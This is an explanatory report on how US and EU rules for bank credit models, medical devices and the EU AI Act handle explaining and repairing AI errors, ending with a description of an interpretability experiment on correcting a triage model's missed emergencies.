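The OCC then published its own framework for examiners on 4 November. The agency uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, for what the law previously called artificial intelligence. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, and the uses it covers include credit decisions (OCC, 2026). The OCC tells examiners to consider the consequences of a failure ahead of technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

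One of this framework's six "pillars", resilience, covers a bank's ability to "detect, contain, recover from, and remediate" failures. Another, assurance, covers evidence that controls continue to work. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), adds that for more consequential systems a bank "may document and test" its arrangements for suspending a system and remedying failures. Explainability is one of several factors a bank could use to classify risk, along with whether a decision is reversible and how much it affects customers.

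According to the summary, monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, and a bank may adapt its testing to systems that give different answers to the same input. Both matter when checking whether a repair has worked. If a language model approves a nurse's application on a second run, that may be luck, so the bank would have to run the application many times. Examiners might ask about the items in the framework, but Morrison Foerster stresses that it creates no enforceable requirements or new expectations for banks.

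### The reasons a refused applicant must get

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to banks of any size, whatever kind of model they use. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must either give her the reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the main ones the lender actually relied on. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

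The required explanation is still quite limited. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short or why that matters. It also requires the lender to disclose an actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used to publish advice on how these duties applied to algorithms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders who decide applications with complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, according to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. Circular 2023-03 dealt with lenders who pick from a sample form that doesn't reflect their real reasons.

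According to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, the CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with one on investigating disputed credit data and another on algorithmic scores in employment. Lenders' duties come from the statute and Regulation B, which the withdrawal didn't change. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) found no indication in the bureau's notice that any of the documents was faulty, and a court may still find their reasoning useful. But lenders and applicants have lost a clear statement from the regulator that using a complicated model doesn't excuse a lender from those duties.

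### A true reason and the next applicant

The nurses' case shows what an accurate notice does and doesn't achieve. Suppose the bank can break each applicant's score into points and approves anyone with at least 200. The invented figures below show one nurse's result.

| Factor | Her points | Average applicant's points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 10 | 45 | −35 |
| Income | 60 | 65 | −5 |
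| Payment history | 110 | 100 | +10 |
| Total | 180 | 210 | −30 |

The bank tells her that the main reason was her length of residence. It can prove this, because with the average number of points for that factor she would have scored 215 and got the loan. The notice may help her, since she can apply to a lender that doesn't consider length of residence, or wait until she has lived in one place for longer. But the bank hasn't changed the model, so a colleague with the same history who applies the next morning also scores 180 and gets the same notice.

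Over a year the bank sends 200 such letters. It buys credit bureau data and finds that 120 of the recipients took out similar loans elsewhere. Of those 120, 6 (5%) defaulted, the same rate as among the bank's own borrowers. This suggests that the refusals were mistakes, but the other lenders may have picked the best of the 200, and with so few defaults the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

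The bank could have noticed the problem earlier from the letters. Lenders have to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, so the bank could count how often each reason appears and investigate a sudden rise in one of them. Regulation B doesn't require the bank to search for faults in the model this way. Unless the treatment of recent movers amounts to illegal discrimination, the bank can keep using the model and still comply with its duty to give reasons for each refusal.

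If the bank decided to act, it would still need to find out which change works. Removing time at address from the model would probably help the nurses, but the model might then approve more students who don't repay, or start using a closely related variable, such as how recently an applicant opened a utility account.

### Disputed credit data

The Fair Credit Reporting Act comes closer to requiring a correction. Suppose a lender refused another applicant because of a missed payment that belonged to someone else with the same name. The lender must tell her which credit bureau supplied the report and that she can dispute it. If she does, the bureau must reinvestigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and must correct or delete information that is inaccurate or that it can't verify. The company that reported the missed payment must also investigate.

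The act also guards against recurrence by requiring bureaus to maintain reasonable procedures to keep deleted information from reappearing in the same person's file. This is a weaker version of what device regulators expect of a corrective action. A bureau that can't verify the missed payment must remove it, even if nobody ever finds out how it got there.

The bureau corrects only one person's record, though. If its matching software confuses people who share a name, deleting one entry doesn't fix the software, and the next person with a common name may have the same trouble. The lender doesn't have to reopen the application after the correction, so the applicant may need to apply again. A dispute wouldn't help the nurse at all, because her file correctly says that she moved eight months ago and the error is in what the model infers from that.

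### Other countries' supervisors

The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, sets out five principles for managing model risk. It applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The fifth principle asks these banks to have procedures for limiting the risk when a model performs poorly, and for independent review of the adjustments they make to a model's output. Independent review is useful because staff who add points to the nurses' scores may be introducing a second error, but a reviewer could approve the extra points and still leave the model unrepaired.

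A 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, discusses accepting less explanation of a model in return for other safeguards. There is a good case for this if a model that nobody can fully explain makes fewer mistakes than a simple one, but much depends on which safeguards the supervisor accepts. A limit on how much the bank may lend using the model would protect the bank from bad loans, but could leave even more nurses without credit. To protect the nurses, the supervisor would have to ask for evidence about the people the model turns away, which is what banks are least likely to have.

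## What does the EU AI Act require when a high-risk system fails?

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a faulty high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, to act at once. It contains no specific test for whether a repair has worked. Unlike the US guidance on bank models, the Act is binding law, and a provider that neglects its duties towards a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but most of its high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 or later.

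An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I lists product laws, including the Medical Device Regulation, and AI in products covered by those laws is generally high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product. In Europe, the credit model used to refuse the nurses would be high-risk under Annex III. The hospital's triage model very probably would be high-risk too, as a medical device and perhaps also under Annex III. The bank and the hospital are "deployers", organisations that use a system under their own authority.

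### Duties before a failure

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", according to the marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The instructions must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the maker of a model that gives no reasons could arguably leave out that description.

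Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", override an output, and stop the system. But they can override only the outputs they see. If a system marks an emergency as routine and a nurse reads the routine cases the next morning, the patient has already waited overnight. Commentators dispute whether Articles 13 and 14 assume that people can fix an error they understand, but neither article requires anyone to repair anything.

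Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but it sets no figure. The provider declares the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions, and largely chooses them itself until there are agreed benchmarks. In the hypothetical hospital trial, the old model caught 70 of 100 emergencies. If the provider had declared a sensitivity of 70%, the 30 misses would be consistent with the instructions, and the provider could argue that the system still conformed to the Act.

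Article 17 requires a documented quality management system, with procedures for managing modifications and for testing before, during and after development. Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to setting an acceptance criterion. It requires the provider to test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before the system goes on the market.

### When a fault comes to light

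Article 72 requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and to use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The triage system's maker would depend heavily on the hospital for this data, since only the doctors know which "routine" messages turned out to be emergencies. The automatic logs that Article 12 requires could help the maker find similar messages, but they needn't record how urgent each message really was.

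If the hospital has reason to think that using the model puts patients at risk, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. If the maker has reason to consider that its system doesn't conform to the Act, Article 20 requires it to "immediately take the necessary corrective actions". Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 20*, the maker can bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it.

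Of the four corrective actions, only bringing the system into conformity can involve a repair. Disabling or recalling the triage model would stop it from missing emergencies at the hospital, while withdrawing it would only keep it from reaching new customers. The maker can take any of these three actions without knowing what went wrong. The Act lets the maker choose among all four "as appropriate" and doesn't require it to attempt a repair first.

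Article 20 also requires the provider to "immediately investigate the causes", but only if it knows that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then inform the authorities of the nature of the non-compliance and of any corrective action it has taken. The article doesn't mention sending them the cause or any test results, and it doesn't require the investigation to be finished before the repair is made. That makes sense in an emergency, when a hospital may need a filter before anyone can explain the failure, but it also means that the provider can submit a repair that has little connection to the cause it reports.

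### Proving that the system conforms again

Article 20 has no procedure for showing that a repaired system conforms again. It doesn't require held-out cases, limit regressions, or set a date for checking whether the fault has come back. US device makers, by comparison, have to verify that a corrective action works and doesn't harm the device.

A determined authority could piece together a standard from other articles. Article 16 requires a provider to demonstrate its system's conformity on a national authority's reasoned request, and Article 11 requires up-to-date technical documentation that shows compliance. The authority could also reuse the thresholds the provider set under Article 9 as pass marks. But the authority has to make the request, and Article 9 expressly covers only tests during development and before the system goes on the market.

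The result could also depend on which measure the provider declared. In the hospital's trial, the changed model caught 82 emergencies instead of 70, but it raised more false alarms, so its share of correct answers fell from 88.0% to 85.6%. It would therefore fall short of a declared accuracy of 88% but exceed a declared sensitivity of 70%. A provider could also fix some kinds of non-conformity without changing the model, for instance by correcting an accuracy figure in the instructions that was too high, but the model would still miss as many emergencies as before.

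The Act sets a more demanding test elsewhere, in a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers general systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, says safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. Recitals only guide interpretation, and this one sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Still, a provider that could only explain how its filter had failed would not pass the test.

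### When a repair needs a new assessment

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must demonstrate through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the only user is the hospital that already has the system. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

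It isn't obvious whether a repair requires a new assessment. On a literal reading of the Act, an unplanned repair that makes a non-conforming system conform has affected its compliance, so the provider needs a new assessment. If "affected" instead means "put at risk", a small output filter might not need one. *Recital 128* points towards the wider reading, since it covers any change that "may affect the compliance" of a system and gives a new operating system as an example. Retraining the triage model would change many of its weights at once, and it's hard to see how a provider could rule out an effect on compliance before testing it.

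A new assessment would be the strongest evidence of a successful repair that the Act demands, but its value depends on who carries it out. For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. For AI in medical devices above the lowest risk classes, an outside organisation called a notified body takes part in the assessment. A company that sells credit models could therefore approve its own repair, while the triage maker would probably have to convince a notified body.

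Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn once they are in use. A change that the provider predetermined at the initial assessment isn't a substantial modification, as the longer extract on SpringLex shows. The technical documentation must describe the change and how the provider will keep the system compliant. This is similar to a US predetermined change control plan, although the article itself doesn't require a test protocol with pass marks.

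The triage model learns only when engineers retrain it, so the exception doesn't literally cover it. But the definition of a substantial modification has much the same effect, because it excludes changes that the provider of any kind of system foresaw or planned. A provider that expects to retrain therefore has good reason to describe retraining in its first assessment. As with a US plan, it's harder to cover an error that nobody has found yet.

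### Serious incidents and the authority's powers

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* defines a "serious incident" as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" matters for triage, where the harm comes from delay, as when a patient dies overnight because their message went to the routine pile.

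The provider must report the incident once it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. It can send an incomplete report first, before it has fully worked out the cause.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate without delay, which includes assessing the risk and taking corrective action. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that retrained its model immediately might destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. It can avoid this by keeping an exact copy of the old version, which is easy if it holds the weights but may be impossible if the system runs on another company's general-purpose model and that company has since replaced the model.

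The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*. Even without a report, Article 79 requires a national market surveillance authority to evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk. If the system doesn't comply, the authority must order the company to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't take "adequate corrective action" in time, the authority must itself restrict the system or take it off the market.

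Fifteen working days is enough time to switch a model off or add a chest-pain filter, but very little time to relabel data, retrain the model and test it on new cases that doctors have judged. The deadline protects patients, though it probably also favours quick patches over removing the cause of the error.

The Act doesn't define "adequate", but the authority has the means to check a fix itself. Article 74 gives it access to the provider's documentation and training and testing data, and to the source code if other checks have proved insufficient. The authority could run the old and new versions on the same messages and count the regressions, but the Act doesn't require it to. Article 82 covers a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, such as a triage model that misses as many emergencies as its instructions state. The authority must then require measures to remove the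 risk.

### What the affected person can ask for

A nurse who was refused a loan in Europe would have a right under Article 86 to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. She would ask the bank, which may have bought the model and know little about how it works inside. The right covers decisions based on most Annex III systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a product, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

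This explanation may tell her more than the US notice, which can consist of the words "length of residence". She might learn how much weight the bank gave to the score and whether a person reviewed it. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new decision or require anyone to repair the model. If the explanation suggests that the bank or its supplier has broken the Act, she can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. That would be the only way her explanation could lead to a correction without her having to negotiate it with the bank.

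### When the rules apply

The main duties were set to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them because the technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. The table gives the new dates, which Cooley also lists.

| What the rules cover | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III), such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
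| High-risk AI in products (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out that the postponement is limited to Chapter III. That chapter contains the duties in Articles 13 to 20 and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The articles on monitoring, incident reports, risky systems and explanations are in Chapter IX, and formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But until those classification rules in Chapter III apply, it's hard to see which providers the incident-reporting duty binds.

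If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays the same. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the model must comply in full if its design changes significantly. This could discourage repairs. The maker of an old triage model might lose its exemption if it rebuilt the model to remove the cause of the misses, but not if it only advised hospitals to have a nurse reread the cases marked routine. Medical device law would still require the maker to deal with the fault, but an old credit model may not be covered by any similar law.

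### The overlap with medical device law

Chakraborty and Setty's *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (2026), written before the amendment, describes the two laws as complementary. The Medical Device Regulation covers clinical safety and performance, and the AI Act adds requirements in areas such as bias and transparency. The maker of the triage system would have to follow both.

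The 2026 regulation left that arrangement in place for now. It moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk rules apply directly, but kept medical devices in. It also lets the Commission limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Because this power covers Article 20, the Commission could decide that a device maker that takes corrective action under device law needn't do so separately under the AI Act. The power doesn't cover the articles on monitoring, incidents and risky systems.

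Incident reporting was already split between the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental-rights law. The maker of the triage system would report the patient's death under the Medical Device Regulation. It would use the AI Act's procedure if, for example, the model discriminated against patients who write poor English.

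### Standards and guidelines

Much of the missing detail could come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow these standards. But if the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

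The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management under Article 17. It deals with changes to AI systems, monitoring, serious incidents and the handling of nonconformities, according to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and the Commission's decision on the standard appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

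The October 2025 draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) defines corrective action as action "to eliminate the cause(s) of a nonconformity" and prevent it from recurring. This quality-management meaning is narrower than Article 20's. Disabling the triage model would satisfy Article 20 without removing the cause of the misses. The draft also defines verification as confirmation through objective evidence, and effectiveness as the extent to which a company achieves its planned results. An effectiveness check would use both definitions. But the standard covers a company's procedures and is the same for every sector, so it can't set a pass mark for a triage model, and a maker could follow it and still release a repair that fails.

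Pass marks and test methods would fit better in a standard on accuracy and robustness under Article 15, but none was available in July, when EN 18286 became the first standard published for the Act. The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft in May, and national members had yet to comment on it.

The European Commission's guidance on serious incidents was due by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published a draft and a reporting template that September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The draft explains what counts as a serious incident and how the duty to report one fits with other reporting laws. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The guidance can interpret Article 73, but it can't add a binding effectiveness check, which the article lacks.

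The Commission must publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. That guidance may be a good place to recommend that providers watch for the return of each fault they have corrected, and to say for how long. The original Act called for a binding template for these plans, but the 2026 amendment made it voluntary to give providers more flexibility.

### General-purpose models

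Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models on which many companies build their own systems. The Act classes the most capable of these as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures to address them" under Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 93 sets no test for whether the measures work, but the Commission doesn't have to rely on the provider's account, because Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model through a technical interface or the source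 code, and to appoint independent experts to do so.

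## Do these rules treat an explanation as proof that an error can be fixed?

On paper, they don't. US device law, US financial rules and the EU AI Act cover explanation and repair in separate provisions, and none of them states that a fault can be fixed if its cause is known. But only device law clearly requires the maker to check that its repair worked. Under the other two, a regulator could easily accept a good explanation in place of a test.

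| Regime | Who gets an explanation | What it is for | Must anyone correct the error? | Proof of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Users of the device, and FDA | Using the device safely and noticing errors | Yes | The maker verifies that the action does no harm and reviews whether it was effective; a PCCP adds pass marks |
| US bank model guidance | The bank's own validators and managers | Judging whether the model is sound | No, the guidance isn't binding | No test specific to repairs; the bank compares predictions with outcomes |
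| US consumer credit law | The refused applicant | Learning the reasons and spotting mistakes in her file | Only wrong data in a credit file | None for the model |
| EU AI Act | Deployers, and people affected by most Annex III decisions | Interpreting, overriding or contesting an output | The provider must act, but withdrawing, disabling or recalling the system can be enough | No test specific to repairs; an authority can ask for proof of conformity |

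Apart from a bank's validators, hardly anyone in the second column can repair a model. A nurse can't retrain the triage system, and a refused applicant can't change the bank's scoring. If lawmakers had meant these explanations to lead to repairs, they would probably have addressed them to engineers.

### The case that the rules assume it anyway

Basu and colleagues think the rules assume, without saying so, that interpretability lets people correct errors as well as detect them. They cite the AI Act's aim that users should notice anomalies, and the FDA's expectation in its 2025 draft guidance that clinicians can tell when a model errs. If the assumption is wrong, they argue, this kind of oversight gives weaker guarantees than people commonly suppose.

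Basu and colleagues' examples are both about detection, so they don't fully support the conclusion. The AI Act contains better evidence. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it with a view to "detecting and addressing" anomalies, but Basu and colleagues' paraphrase omits "addressing". *Article 13* requires the provider to choose a type and degree of transparency that helps it and the deployer meet their obligations in Section 3 of the same chapter, which includes Article 20 on corrective action. *Article 73* lists corrective action among the things that an investigation of a serious incident "shall include", which seems to treat a repair as one of the findings.

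A March 2025 workshop held by the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, came closer to stating the premise outright. According to the MHRA's report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, developers need to understand "how their tools work and how to fix any issues". But the report isn't formal policy, and saying what developers need to understand is a much weaker claim than saying that developers who understand a fault will be able to fix it.

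### What it means to "address" an anomaly

Article 14 goes on to list an overseer's powers, such as overriding an output, but repairing the model isn't one of them. A nurse who finds a message about a heart attack in the routine pile and rings the patient has addressed the anomaly, but the model will sort the next such message the same way.

The same article aims oversight particularly at risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements". This wording implies that some errors will survive everything the provider has done to remove them, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that understanding an error is enough to fix it.

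The other two provisions don't support the argument much either. Section 3 also requires the hospital to suspend a system that puts patients at risk, and the hospital can do that knowing only that something is wrong. Article 73 is untidily worded, but a provider that investigated an incident thoroughly and then took no corrective action would still be in breach.

The hidden-premise argument fits FDA's draft even less well. FDA wrote that telling users about a significant clinical risk "alone may not be an adequate risk control". It also warned that badly designed explainability tools could "significantly mislead users", and asked makers to test them. The agency accepted that, for some deep neural networks, it may not be feasible to give users a complete understanding of a recommendation, even with full information on the inputs and weights. If FDA thought that correction depended on explanation,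 it would have a hard time authorizing devices that use those networks.

The rules make a narrower assumption, that a person who understands a system is better at noticing and overriding its errors. This is plausible but needs testing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it still is to define when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. FDA's draft lists circumstances that make misinterpretation more likely, including urgent decisions, users with little training in reading a model's output, and models that change through updates. All three could apply to a nurse working through a triage list.

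Basu and colleagues recommend that regulators demand empirical evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors. That is good advice, even if they overstate what current law assumes. In its draft, FDA already asks makers that offer an explanation tool to show that the tool works for its users, which is part of this evidence.

### Where the rules look at results

Device law gives the clearest evidence that these rules don't treat an explanation as proof that an error can be fixed, because a maker has to investigate the cause and then separately check its remedy. In one warning letter, reposted by the vendor Ofni Systems, the maker knew that resistors were failing and had issued a software update in response. FDA objected because the update could detect the failures but wouldn't prevent them. A probe that flags likely missed emergencies would be open to the same objection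 if its maker presented it as a correction.

Although banks can ignore it, the bank guidance is also some evidence that supervisors value results, since a bank can carry out outcomes analysis whether or not anyone can explain the model.

Article 20 of the AI Act lets a provider withdraw, disable or recall a system, which suggests that not every understood fault can be fixed. But those options might exist simply because repairs take time. The wording is stronger in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 82*, which covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. The authority must require the company to ensure that such a system "no longer presents that risk", which an explanation alone could not do. The company must also extend the corrective action to all the systems concerned that it has sold in the EU. The article doesn't name a test, however, so the authority has to decide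 how to tell whether the risk has gone.

### When an explanation takes software out of device law

In one place in US law, an explanation can change how much proof a maker must provide. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one condition is that the software must enable health professionals to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, with the intention that they don't rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient.

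Software that meets all the conditions isn't a device, so the corrective action rules for devices don't apply to it, and its maker has no duty under device law to verify a repair. Congress relied on the doctor to catch errors and did not assume that the maker could repair them. In this case an explanation does partly replace proof, although it does so before anything has gone wrong.

The hospital's triage model probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption. Nurses leave the routine pile until morning, so they rely on the model almost completely overnight. If the model is a deep neural network, they may also be unable to usefully review the basis for its output. The exemption therefore tends to leave the least explainable software under device law, where the maker has to show that its repairs work.

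### What a reviewer might accept

A regulator's staff can treat an explanation as proof even when the law doesn't. Suppose the triage maker writes to a European authority that its annotators had mislabelled 400 messages about chest pain, and that it has corrected the labels and retrained the model. Because the remedy fits the stated cause, a test may seem unnecessary, even though the bad labels could have produced only a few of the misses and the retraining could have caused new ones. The letter still contains what Article 20 requires, so an authority with a long queue might well close the file.

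A US bank examiner could insist on even less, but an FDA inspector can ask for the record showing that the maker verified its corrective action. A maker without that record has broken the rules, however good its explanation is. But the record might show only that the new model gets right the 400 relabelled messages it was trained on, and the inspector would have to notice that this proves very little.

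It's hard to know how often this happens, since device makers keep their own corrective action files and bank examiners' findings are confidential. But there is some reason to worry, because FDA's draft mentions evidence that suitable transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. That measures trust, and people can trust an inaccurate device. Delegates at the MHRA workshop argued that limited knowledge of a system can make its users overconfident. Regulatory staff may be harder to persuade than ordinary users, but they read explanations written by companies with a strong interest in convincing them.

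### Explanation or proven performance

Researchers disputed the value of explanations well before these rules took their present form. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam wrote in 2021 that current approaches to explainability in health care offer "false hope". As Basu and colleagues summarize their argument, post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has answered, don't reliably show when the model is wrong. If they are right, such an explanation may not even help a doctor notice errors, let alone support a repair.

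Cynthia Rudin had proposed a different remedy in 2019, arguing that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use inherently interpretable models. This would make errors easier to work on. Suppose the bank that refused the nurse used a scorecard that only added up points. Giving everyone the average 45 points for time at address would get her the loan. It would also raise a student's score from 175 (10 for address, 50 for income and 115 for payment history) to 210, above the 200 needed.

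Before making the change, the bank could list everyone the change would admit, which is far more than it could learn by reasoning about the weights of a large neural network. But the scorecard doesn't show whether the student will repay. Even with a perfectly transparent model, the bank needs data on outcomes to find out whether its correction is an improvement.

It's also unclear how far Rudin's remedy extends to models that read free text. One of the two language models in Basu and colleagues' experiment had a layer of 33,732 medical concepts that engineers could inspect and reset, but resetting them didn't reliably correct the model's errors.

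Academics at the MHRA workshop reported that some users will adopt AI based on its performance alone, while others, especially those who want a human expert involved, insist on knowing why it gave an output. The first group has the better argument when judging a repair, because the hospital can count missed emergencies before and after a change without knowing how the model works.

But performance figures can mislead too. FDA describes two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease. One app rejects more photographs as low quality, including some good photographs of difficult cases, so it scores better without being any better at diagnosis. A buyer who saw only the accuracy figure might choose the worse product, but knowing how the app handles photographs would prompt them to count the rejected ones.

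Opinion has since moved a little closer to both critics. The MHRA report lists problems identified in the agency's earlier work, including that explanation methods often add an interpretation without revealing how the model itself works. This is close to Ghassemi and colleagues' complaint. Workshop participants added that SHAP and LIME, two common methods for estimating how much each input mattered, rely on models that themselves need explaining. The report also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, which supports Rudin. A credit model with a dozen inputs may well be interpretable without losing accuracy, but that's harder to believe of a system that has to understand patients' own descriptions of their symptoms.

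### What an explanation is good for when it repairs nothing

An explanation can help someone contest a decision. The European consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair or erroneous decisions if they don't know why a company made them. The right to an explanation in the European Commission's *Article 86* serves this purpose, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes the explanation as a foundation for exercising other rights. If a bank explained a decision by telling an applicant that she had moved three times in a year, when she hadn't moved at all, she could get her own case corrected without any change to the model.

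An explanation can also help settle who is responsible. Suppose a model classified a patient's emergency message as routine because the hospital's computer had cut off the second half. The model's maker might have nothing to correct, and an authority that ordered it to retrain the model would waste time. If the model received the full message and still missed the emergency, the maker would bear much more responsibility.

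An explanation is most useful to a regulator judging a repair when it suggests what to test. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which the agency wrote with its British and Canadian counterparts, describes transparency as helping people "detect and investigate errors". It encourages makers to disclose known failure modes and any patient groups that their data represents poorly. If the triage maker discloses that its model relies heavily on clinical vocabulary, the hospital can collect records of emergencies that patients described in everyday words and run the old and new versions on them.

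## Does finding the internal cause of an error make it possible to fix it?

Finding the internal cause of an error sometimes makes it possible to fix it. Engineers have repaired models after finding that the models had learned the wrong thing from their training data, or relied on information they should have ignored. They have had much less success with the triage maker's problem, in which a signal inside the model rises for an emergency but barely affects the output. Basu and colleagues ran the most direct test of that problem. Their result is a reason for caution, although some of its headline figures are not well supported.

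### Tools for looking inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. These numbers are its internal activity. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the two models in the triage experiment, has 28 layers and uses 3,584 numbers per token in each layer. Researchers can read or change these numbers in several ways.

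- A probe learns to predict a label, such as "emergency", from the activity, and changes nothing in the model.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activity as a mixture of "features", only a few of which should be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can recognise, such as mentions of chest pain.
- In activation patching, they copy activity from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes. If activity from a correctly flagged emergency makes the model flag a missed one, that activity matters to the decision.
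- A concept bottleneck is a built-in layer of named concepts, which engineers can read and reset.
- Steering usually means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activity while the model runs. To find one, researchers often average the activity over two groups of examples and subtract one average from the other.

### The triage experiment

Basu and colleagues assembled 400 short cases, of which 144 contained a hazard and 256 were harmless. A physician wrote half, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians decided the right answer for each case.

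The two models, Qwen and Steerling-8B, have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Each model wrote a free-text reply to each case, and a program searched the replies for phrases such as "call 911" or "same day". By this count, Steerling flagged 51 of the 144 hazards, while Qwen flagged 65 and also raised 40 false alarms.

A probe on Qwen's activity did far better. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.982, which means it would score a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case 98.2% of the time. Guessing would achieve this 50% of the time. Basu and colleagues concluded that the model had near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but failed to act on it. They then tried four ways to correct the misses.

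| Method | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control: corrected, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, hazard concepts set to zero (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85, 29 of 47 |
| Concept bottleneck, hazard concepts set high (Steerling) | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | none reported |
| Autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79, 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none reported |
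| Activation patching, strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
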